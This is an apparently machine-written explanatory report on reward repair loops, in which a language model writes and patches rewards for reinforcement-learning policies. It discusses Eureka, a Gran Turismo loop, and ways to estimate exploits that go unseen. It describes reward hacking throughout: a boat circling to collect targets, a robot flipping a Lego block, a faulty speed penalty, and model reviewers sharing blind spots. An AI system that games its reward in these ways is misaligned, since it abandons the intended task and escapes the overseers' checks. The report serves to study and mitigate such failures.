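# Reward repair loops in which a language model patches the exploits it observes

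## What a reward repair loop is

A reward repair loop is a training procedure in which a language model writes the reward for another learning system, then revises it based on how that system behaves after training. The cycle repeats until the results are good enough or the budget runs out. Researchers have used such loops on simulated robots, racing games and grid puzzles, and to train other language models. The best-known example, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), uses training statistics to revise rewards for simulated robots.

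### Policies, rewards and shaping

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy so that its total reward rises, without showing it the right actions. If the reward leaves out something the designer wants, training does not steer the policy toward it.

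Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which a bicycle stands on a row of four positions, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row, in either direction, earns −1 point, and the final step into the goal earns 100. A straight ride from the first position takes three moves and the final step, so it earns 97. Every detour lowers the total, so a policy that maximises this reward rides straight to the goal.

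An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and every move looks equally bad until it happens to reach the goal. This hardly matters with four positions, but in a longer task it can stop learning altogether. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a grid puzzle that requires finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal square. With a reward only at the end, the policies succeeded in 2.3% of attempts. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping.

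Shaping can go wrong even in the bicycle example. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so the straight ride earns 106. But the bicycle can also roll forward one position and back again forever, earning 1 point each time. After 107 round trips, it has more points than the straight ride earns, but it is back where it started. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

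An exploit is a way of earning high reward without doing the intended task, and using one is reward hacking. The standard historical example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

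OpenAI did not add those points, which were already part of the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) still treats the boat as a case of bad shaping, which seems right because the targets served as rewards along the way.

There is a form of shaping that avoids the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add to every move from *s* to *s′* the amount

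F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Take γ = 1 and give the bicycle's four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still gains 3 points, but a backward move now loses 3, and a round trip costs 2 points, just as it did before any shaping. Ng and his co-authors proved that shaping of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out, is that the additions cancel over a whole run and leave the same constant for every policy that starts in the same place. No policy can gain by looping.

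Language models that write rewards are not restricted to this form. Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards carry no such guarantee, and models usually write ad hoc bonuses. Exploits are therefore to be expected, and a person or an automated system has to find them.

### One turn of the loop

In this report, "the writer" means the language model that writes and revises the reward. One turn of the loop has five steps, and information can be lost at each. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop for the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

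The first step is to give the writer a task description. Here it asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The researchers deliberately kept it vague. They also supplied the names, types and comments of the variables that describe the game's state, but no code for the game's physics. This step leaves out whatever the person asking took for granted. Krakovna and her co-authors observe that most false assumptions in a task description are details the designer never thought of.

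Second, the writer turns the description into a reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten candidate programs per round, each a weighted sum of smaller components, and a filter selected five for training. The writer had to express "good sportsmanship" as arithmetic on the available variables, and any part it did not translate was left out of the reward. The system ran each program on random inputs and returned it with the error message if it crashed, but this test could not detect a working program that rewarded the wrong behavior.

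The third step is to train a policy on the reward. A production-level agent for this game takes about ten days to train on one high-end processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. During the search, Ma and colleagues trained each policy for a fifth as long as the final one. Such a short run may not reveal exploits that take long practice to discover. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger learning algorithm can likewise find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. Short runs can also mislead the writer in other ways. On one grid puzzle, Wang and colleagues measured 49% final success when the trial runs lasted 300 attempts and 100% when they lasted 800. These results are noisy, since 500 attempts gave 40% and there were only three runs per setting.

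The fourth step produces a feedback summary, which is everything the writer sees about the trained policy. It may contain statistics, transcripts, video or a written description. Any behaviour the summary leaves out is invisible in later steps. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot told to trot, which may learn to pull itself along with its front legs while dragging the hind ones. The robot earns a high reward because it moves forward, and training statistics alone may show nothing wrong. The paper's system therefore has a second model watch videos of the robot.

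Video helps only as far as the model can interpret it. In the Gran Turismo loop, GPT-4.1 compared the trained agents in pairs to pick the best one. Given both driving data and video, it agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% agreement among those people. With video alone, its agreement with them fell to 63%. The writer then receives feedback only on the winning agent, so that round's feedback omits any exploit found only by one of the other four.

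Finally, the writer revises the reward. It receives the old reward, that reward's values during training and a summary of the best agent's behaviour, supplied by a human or a language model. To repair an exploit, the writer must first recognise a behaviour in the summary as an exploit and then write a patch, a change meant to stop that exploit from earning reward. A patch can fail or make a new exploit possible. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

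### What a revision may be fixing

A poor result can have causes other than reward hacking. The reward may be too weak to learn from because the bonuses are too small to guide the policy. Or the program may contain a coding error. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, writers confused the numbers that stand for the policy's actions, or read data fields that the documentation did not mention. Both problems call for a revision, even though the policy has not found a way around the task.

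An exploit is different because the policy learns to collect a lot of reward. One reward in the same audit gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The policy learned to collect these points by walking in circles, and it solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. An exploit doesn't require a bug in the code. Krakovna and colleagues describe a task in which a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward correctly measured what its designers had specified, the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot raised that face by flipping the block over. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

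The categories can overlap, since a coding error may create an exploit by rewarding the wrong action. The diagnosis still affects what the writer does next. A writer who wrongly thinks the circling policy needs more encouragement might raise the bonus for forward steps, which would reward circling even more.

### The written reward and the independent score

The written reward is not enough to tell which diagnosis is correct, because a policy that has mastered the task and one that has found a good exploit both earn a high reward. Telling them apart requires an independent score that measures the intended task and is kept outside the written reward (Eureka calls it the fitness function). For the boat, this could simply have been whether the agent finished the race. A high reward with a poor independent score suggests an exploit, while low values on both suggest that the reward is too weak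 to learn from.

A model's rating of a video is a poor substitute for such a score. Sadikoglu and colleagues evaluated trotting robots in two ways. A video-language model rated how well the movement matched the request, on a scale up to 5, and a separate program computed a percentage from the simulator's record of survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. The robot trained with one older method got 4.61 from the video model and 9.8% from the program, while the robot from the researchers' own system got 4.67 and 86.8%. The program multiplies its four factors, so a single bad one, such as the wrong speed, can make the whole score low, and the first robot may well have looked like it was trotting. Even so, the video ratings barely differed between two robots with very different simulator scores.

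Some loops show the independent score to the reward writer or use it to choose among rewards. The Gran Turismo loop had no independent score during the search. Ma and colleagues argue that a formula for good racing conduct is not necessarily easier to write than the reward itself. They measured conduct only after the search, using the time an agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the legal track. They added the second measure because some agents were gaining an advantage from illegal shortcuts. The limits on these measures came from GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, whose reward was designed by human experts.

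All ten final agents stayed within the limits when a human wrote the feedback text, but only three of ten did when a language model wrote it. The rest of the procedure was the same, so the source of the feedback mattered a great deal. It is unclear from the counts whether the model overlooked the collisions and shortcuts, or described them and the writer patched them badly. The two measures are also only proxies for sportsmanship, since an agent could presumably drive unfairly within both limits.

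### Variants and the central claim

The reward in these examples is a program that computes a number from the state of a game or simulator. Other loops revise a verifier, a program that determines the reward by checking a submitted solution, for instance by running tests on computer code. This is common when the policy is itself a language model. Each action is then the next piece of text, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. In a third kind of loop, the writer revises criteria in plain language, such as a grading rubric, which another model may apply as a judge. All three kinds of reward can be exploited. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

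The central claim about reward repair loops is that they remove only the exploits that the writer can recognise in the feedback summary. The residual exploits, which still earn reward when the loop stops, would then be the ones the writer cannot recognise. A blind spot is a class of exploits that a given model fails to recognise however often it looks, so further rounds with the same writer would not remove residual exploits of that class.

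## The argument that the exploits left over are the ones the writer cannot recognise

The central claim rests on four premises:

1. Training finds exploits that pay.
2. The writer patches only the exploits it recognises.
3. Recognition has stable gaps, so the writer misses some exploits however often it looks.
4. The loop stops when the writer sees nothing wrong.

If all four premises hold, the exploits left over are the ones the writer cannot recognise. An exploit that increases reward eventually appears in the trained policy's behaviour. If the writer recognises it, the writer patches it and another round begins; otherwise the loop stops and the exploit stays in the final reward. But each premise has exceptions, which narrow the claim considerably.

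### Whether training finds exploits that pay

The theoretical case for expecting exploits is that optimising a reward can sacrifice the things it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

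Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. If no amount can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

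The loss is larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss has no limit under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, loosely, pushing the world a long way in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being does more harm.

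A reward written by a language model is usually an incomplete objective of this kind. If a racing reward counts speed and position but not contact with other cars, the theorem gives a reason to expect that training will produce a driver that hits other cars when avoiding them would slow it down. However, the theorem assumes that optimisation runs to the end, and real training runs stop earlier.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a written reward can mislead training at all. Let J₁(π) be the total that a policy π can expect under the written reward, and J₂(π) its total under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

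J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the written reward and lowers the true one.

In a simple example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on it while being truly worth less. A reward that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Wrong amounts can also make a reward hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a reward that gives 1 point for each room scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3).

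This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. For a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists. But most policies in reinforcement learning choose their actions with some probability, and there are infinitely many such policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all of them, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one gives every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies close to the best one does not change the result. So patches can make a useful reward unhackable only if the patched reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

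This is less of a problem for repair loops than it sounds. The definition counts even trivial reversals and includes policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and co-authors, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

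Even so, a small mistake in the reward can be enough to create an exploit. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the written reward gives a very large amount, M, for reaching the goal and a much smaller amount for an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the policy must stay in an ordinary state for a very long time, so it can get the large reward only rarely. Staying at the intermediate stage gives a higher average reward, M/20, so the best policy under the written reward never goes on to the goal. Language models routinely write bonuses for intermediate stages, so an exploit could realistically arise this way.

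The premise is therefore reasonable as a tendency. Training often finds an exploit that scores highly, but it does not find every exploit in the reward.

### An illustration with five exploits

Suppose a reward contains five exploits, A to E, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points respectively. The writer can recognise A, B and D but not C or E. Suppose also that training always settles on the highest-scoring exploit still open, and that each patch closes exactly one exploit.

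In the first round the policy uses A, and the writer patches it. In the second round the policy moves to B, and the writer patches that too. In the third round the policy uses C, but the writer finds nothing wrong in the feedback summary, and the loop stops.

C, D and E are all still open. The central claim is true of C, the exploit the final policy uses, but not of D. The writer would have recognised D immediately, but D never appeared in a feedback summary because the policy used C, which earned more reward. The claim holds for exploits in use when the loop stops, but not for all the exploits still open. If somebody else patched C, the policy would move to D, the writer would patch it, and the loop would stop again at E.

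D doesn't matter for the policy that comes out of this loop, because an exploit does no harm if training never finds it. But D could become harmful if people use the reward again and fix C, train for longer, or switch to a stronger learning algorithm.

### Patches that do more than the writer intended

A patch can close exploits that the writer did not recognise, and it can also open new ones that the writer did not intend. It is therefore not true by definition that the writer patches only what it recognises.

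A patch may close exploits nobody saw. Suppose the writer sees the bicycle from the shaping example rocking between the first two positions to collect its 3-point bonus. A narrow patch would cancel the bonus for that one move, and the bicycle could then rock between the second and third positions. A better patch would take back the 3 points for every backward move, closing every such loop on the row, including the ones the policy never tried. Something similar seems to happen with verifiers in hacker-fixer loops (covered later), where weaker models' patches have held against stronger attackers.

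The best reason to think the central claim is too pessimistic is that a repair can also remove an exploit the writer cannot recognise, if it has the same cause as one the writer did recognise. How often this happens depends on whether the writer repairs the cause or only the behaviour it observed. Even repairing the cause can't remove an exploit that shares no cause with anything the writer has noticed.

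A patch may also open a new exploit. A writer that sees a racing agent bumping into other cars might add a bonus for every second spent clear of them, and the agent could then collect the bonus by parking. Any writer shown the parked car would presumably recognise the problem and repair it in one more round. If the budget runs out before that round, the last patch leaves an easily recognised exploit in the final reward. In that case, the remaining exploit is little evidence of what the writer cannot recognise.

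### When the loop stops

Many loops have a fixed budget, so they can stop before the writer has patched every exploit it recognises. In the example with five exploits, a budget of one round would leave B open even though the writer recognises it. The shorter the loop, the less reason there is to attribute the remaining exploits to blind spots.

An independent score can also keep the loop going when it would otherwise have stopped. In the third round the writer sees nothing wrong with C, but a low independent score would show that the policy is failing at the task. Without recognising the exploit, the writer can try a different reward and see whether the score improves, or the procedure can discard the reward and choose another candidate. This is a serious objection to the central claim, because the loop can then remove an exploit that nobody has identified.

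Which exploits an independent score reveals depends on what it measures. If a repair loop for a racing game uses finishing time as its independent score, it will reveal an agent that circles in a lagoon instead of finishing, but not one that wins by ramming its rivals. A person who leaves an attribute out of the task description may well leave it out of the score too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a version of this process in their model. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. The researchers proved that the human keeps gaining if the objective always names the attributes that currently give the largest gain in value for the resources they use, the robot wastes no resources, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the updates. If the robot can be wasteful, the only safe choice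 in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

This is good theoretical support for revising a reward repeatedly instead of writing it once. But the theory assumes a human who sees every attribute, including those the current objective omits, and knows how much each one matters. A writer with a blind spot lacks that knowledge. It will not add the missing attribute to the reward, because it does not recognise anything in the feedback summary as a loss.

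### Stable gaps and chance misses

A writer can miss an exploit because it has a blind spot, meaning it is unable to recognise that exploit, or because it overlooked the exploit this time. A second invented example shows how the share of misses due to each cause changes as the writer looks again.

Suppose the writer never recognises one tenth of exploits, and misses each of the others with a chance of 0.2 per look. Suppose too that every exploit is visible on every look and that the looks are independent. After k looks, the share of exploits that the writer has still not recognised is

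0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^k.

| Looks | Share of exploits left | Part of these that the writer can never recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 74% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 93% |

After one look, nearly two thirds of the remaining exploits were missed by chance, so the claim that the writer cannot recognise them is wrong. After three looks, the claim is true of almost all the exploits that remain. Further looks remove very few, because the share of exploits remaining can't fall below 10%.

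Some real exploits will fall between those the writer reliably recognises and those it never can. If the writer misses an exploit nine times out of ten, it has a 73% chance of missing it on all of its first three looks. In a short loop, an exploit like that is hard to tell apart from one the writer can never recognise.

Some evidence that language models have stable gaps comes from a related task, finding security flaws in code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models' findings with a reference list, sorted by type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found everything on the list in ten of seventeen categories, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It found nothing in four others, including cross-site request forgery and insecure transport. Random misses would have been spread more evenly across categories. However, the reference list came from a scanner sold by Snyk, which produced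 the benchmark, so the zeros may partly reflect differences between the model's and the scanner's criteria for a flaw.

Other misses look temporary. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models files that contained one, three, five or nine flaws. In C code, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one and 46% when each had nine. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, in *MultiVulnBench*, call this "count bias". The models evidently could recognise many of the flaws but tended to stop after reporting a few. A reward writer with the same tendency would miss some exploits whenever a policy used several at once, but it could catch them in a later round, after patching the ones it had reported.

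A more specific worry is that the writer reviews a reward it wrote itself. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error less readily when it is their own. He put the same error, for example a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. Across 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. The models did not lack the knowledge, since they could correct the same error in a user's message.

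That figure is weaker evidence about reward repair than it might seem. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, so this is not a blind spot in the sense used here. Reasoning models had a small or even negative gap. Tsui also warns that the 64.5% comes from planted errors. When he showed models their own real errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A repair loop also usually gives the old reward back to the writer in a new prompt, which is closer to the condition in which the models did well.

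### Whether a second model sees more

A second model could inspect the same feedback summary and perhaps catch what the first one missed. This helps less the more the two models' errors overlap, and researchers have measured that overlap in several ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Upgrading both the writer and its reviewer may therefore reduce their errors but increase the share they have in common.

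Adding reviewers does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened less than once. A standard formula turns such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

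n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

Choosing reviewers from different model families helps surprisingly little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same statements, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

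The arithmetic explains why. If two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises this share to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. If each model's error rate instead falls to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share drops to 4.2%. In this example, a more accurate reviewer helps more than one whose errors are only less correlated with the writer's.

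Models can share an error without showing doubt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult questions and found that both sides tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the sample is too small to prove much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families does not make errors independent when all the judges receive the same prompt. This suggests giving a second reviewer different material from the first, such as video instead of statistics, but the experiment did not test this.

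Still, a second model can be useful in a repair loop, more for suggesting possible exploits than for voting on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, and nobody could have picked them out without an answer key. A suspected exploit is often easier to check, because the loop can patch it, train again and test whether the independent score improves. This advantage holds as long as false alarms do not use up too many training runs.

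None of these studies tested whether models recognise reward hacking, but they show that two models should not count as independent reviewers until someone has measured their overlap on the task.

### Measuring exploits that nobody saw

Nobody can count unrecognised exploits directly, but there are several indirect ways to estimate how many there are or how much they matter.

One way to estimate how many exploits the writer misses is to plant some. A researcher adds ten known loopholes to a reward, trains policies that use them, and counts how many the writer recognises. Because the researcher knows the total, the miss rate for planted exploits is exact. Software engineers have used the same idea for decades. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace it to Mills, who added artificial defects to a program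 and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones remained. They also report an objection from Musa and his co-authors that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Planted exploits are probably easier to find too, since a researcher can plant only those they have thought of. A good result on them may therefore overstate the share of natural exploits the writer would recognise.

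Held-out tests are independent scores that neither the writer nor the selection procedure uses. A policy that scores well during the loop and badly on a held-out test has probably found an exploit, even if no one can identify it. In the example with five exploits, such a test would show signs of C, which the final policy uses, but not of D or E.

After the loop has ended, people or stronger models can attack the final reward to find exploits the writer missed. The number they find is a minimum, because others may remain. People may be especially useful here because their errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. On the data where nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, Kohli reports a figure of 5.8 for human annotators. That comparison may favour people, though, because the answers counted as correct were the majority view of human annotators.

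Capture-recapture estimates the number of exploits that no reviewer found. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry a mark. With two reviewers, the estimated total number of exploits is ab/c, where a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and c is the number both found. Subtracting the exploits already found from this total gives the estimated number missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician Pólya with applying this formula to proofreaders.

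Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a reward and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is about 25, since 15 is 60% of 25. Together they found 23, so about 2 remain.

The reasoning holds only if the reviewers work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find. Shared blind spots break both conditions. Suppose the reward contains ten more flaws that neither reviewer can recognise. The counts of 20, 15 and 12 and the estimate of 25 stay the same, but the true total is now 35. Differences in difficulty cause a smaller underestimate, because both reviewers find the easy flaws and the overlap makes the search look more complete than it is.

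Briand and colleagues checked the method against documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out conditions for applying the method to incomplete logs of what AI agents did. In a repair loop, both reviewers would have to examine the same version of the reward, because each patch changes the set of exploits they are trying to count. Language models' errors overlap so much that an estimate from two of them is best read as a minimum.

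For some purposes, the number of undiscovered exploits matters less than the chance of running into one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates that chance for software bugs. If users have met bugs n times, and s different bugs have turned up exactly once, then s/n is, on average, at least the chance that the next encounter involves a new bug. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. Applied to a trained policy, the method could show whether exploits that have not yet appeared are likely to matter. But it counts only the exploits that reviewers recognise. If a policy used an exploit in all of a thousand attempts and reviewers took it for normal behaviour, the exploit would not affect the estimate.

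## Eureka: revising rewards from training statistics

Eureka, introduced by Ma and colleagues in 2023, is the template for most later systems in which a language model writes and revises rewards as code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still calls it the canonical example. The language model receives only numbers from training, with no view of the robot's movement. But the loop chooses among rewards using an independent score, so it can drop a reward that is being exploited even if the language model doesn't detect the exploit.

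### How the loop works

GPT-4 writes the rewards, and the policies control simulated robots, including a humanoid, a quadcopter and a five-fingered hand. GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as making the humanoid run as fast as possible, and the lines of the simulator's source code that define what the policy observes, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. A script extracts these lines, which show the variables a reward can use but contain no existing reward for GPT-4 to copy.

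The language model then writes 16 candidate rewards. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 worked. The system trains a policy on each working candidate and scores the policy with the fitness function, Eureka's independent score. The language model then receives the highest-scoring reward and its training statistics, and writes 16 new versions. After five iterations, Eureka returns the best reward found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per environment, trying up to 400 rewards for each.

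The language model receives the statistics as a text called the reward reflection. Each reward function must return its components separately, such as an object's orientation and its distance from the fingertips. The reflection lists each component's value at ten points during training, along with its maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the fitness score and the length of the attempts.

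The component values matter because a low score alone doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault. When Ma and colleagues removed these values and left only the fitness score, the average normalised score on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator fell by 28.6%. Metrics alone also help the reward writer very little on some grid-world tasks, covered in the next section. Two iterations of 16 candidates, with revision in between, also produced better rewards than one batch of 32.

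To keep the prompt short, Eureka gives the language model only the latest selected reward and its reflection, with almost nothing from earlier rounds. If a revision accidentally removes a patch, nothing in the next prompt shows that the patch existed.

### What the revision prompt asks

Below the statistics, the prompt asks for an improved reward that solves the task better. It adds three tips for reading the numbers, which amount to the following:

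1. If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the entire reward.
2. If a component hardly changes during training, the policy cannot optimise it in its present form, so rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
3. If a component is much larger than the others, bring it down to a suitable range.

All of this advice is about whether a policy can learn from the reward. The prompt has no instruction to check whether the trained policy does the task as intended, or how it earned an unusually high value on a reward component. A language model that follows the tips will look for rewards that are too weak or badly scaled, but it has little reason to look for exploits.

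Eureka's tip about large reward components might weaken an exploit by accident. If a racing agent collects most of its reward by circling through the same bonus, that bonus will be much larger than the other components, and the language model writing the reward may reduce it. But a harmless bonus with larger values looks the same in the statistics. Circling may also remain the behaviour with the highest reward after the bonus is reduced.

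The tip about components that hardly change can mislead the language model. One published reward for a humanoid had a speed component and a posture component, which rewarded keeping the torso high. During training the speed component rose from about 1 to more than 200, while the posture component stayed at about 3.3. The language model inferred that posture had little effect on learning. It rescaled both components and added a penalty for using energy, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. However, a constant value does not prove that a component is useless. The posture component may be what kept the torso at a good height.

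### A faulty penalty that raised the score

Another published edit shows how an error can get through the loop. The task is to make a simulated hand turn an object to a target orientation. The fitness function counts how many targets in a row the hand reaches. The writer's first reward had a single component,

exp(−20*d*),

where *d* measures how far the object's orientation is from the target. The component is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the difference grows. The policy trained on this reward reached a fitness score of 9.29.

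The writer judged the component mostly adequate and decided to add a penalty for spinning the object too fast. If ω is the speed of the spin, the revised reward was exp(−20*d*) − P(ω), with

P(ω) = 0 when ω ≤ 5, and

P(ω) = exp(−10(ω − 5)) when ω > 5.

The writer described this as a penalty for large angular velocities, but above the threshold the penalty shrinks as speed increases. Just above the threshold it is almost 1, the maximum value of the orientation component. It falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, to 0.007 at 5.5, and to practically zero at 6. The policy can therefore avoid the penalty either by turning the object slowly or by spinning it very fast. A penalty of 1 − exp(−10(ω − 5)) above the threshold would have grown with speed, as the writer intended.

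The revised reward scored 10.43, an improvement on the first. The next reflection would have listed the average penalty, which would be near zero whether the hand had learned to turn the object gently or was spinning it far above the threshold. The fitness function doesn't measure speed, so its score would not distinguish these cases either. The same problem occurs in another reward in the paper, which contains a penalty of the same shape with a threshold of 0.5.

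It is unclear whether the policy exploited the gap. The higher score may not be due to the edit, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search and scores vary between training runs. The example still shows that a patch can fail to do what its writer says it does even when every number in the summary looks fine.

### What the results measure

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 29 environments with ten kinds of robot. Nine environments came from Isaac Gym and 20 from a benchmark of tasks for two robot hands. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The human rewards were a demanding baseline because they came from the researchers who designed the tasks.

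The 83% figure appears to include ties as well as wins. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%.

The normalised score compares three policies on the same task:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|.

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function, without shaping. A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward did no better than this baseline, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as the human reward. A few scores were extremely high, including 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward. To keep a handful of tasks from dominating the average, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3.

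Every figure in this comparison comes from the fitness function that Eureka also used to pick the winning rewards, so the comparison is not a held-out test. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each winner, which guards against a lucky training run but doesn't make the score independent of the search. The results are still good evidence that Eureka can find rewards that raise a given score. The training settings suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage in that respect. The results don't cover behaviour that the score leaves out.

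The Kettle task shows how much a score can leave out. The task description is to hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and to pour water from the kettle into the bucket. The fitness function only checks whether the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. In one experiment, the loop started from the human reward, which had a success rate of 11%, and a single revision raised this to 91%. The revised reward function rewarded keeping the fingers near the two handles and bringing the spout close to the bucket. Neither the reward nor the fitness function measured whether any water left the kettle, so a policy could have reached 91% without pouring.

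### Which exploits the fitness function can reject

Eureka can remove an exploit that nobody has recognised because it selects among candidate rewards using an independent fitness score. If a humanoid collects a large posture bonus by standing still, its fitness score is low, and the loop will probably continue from one of the other 15 candidates.

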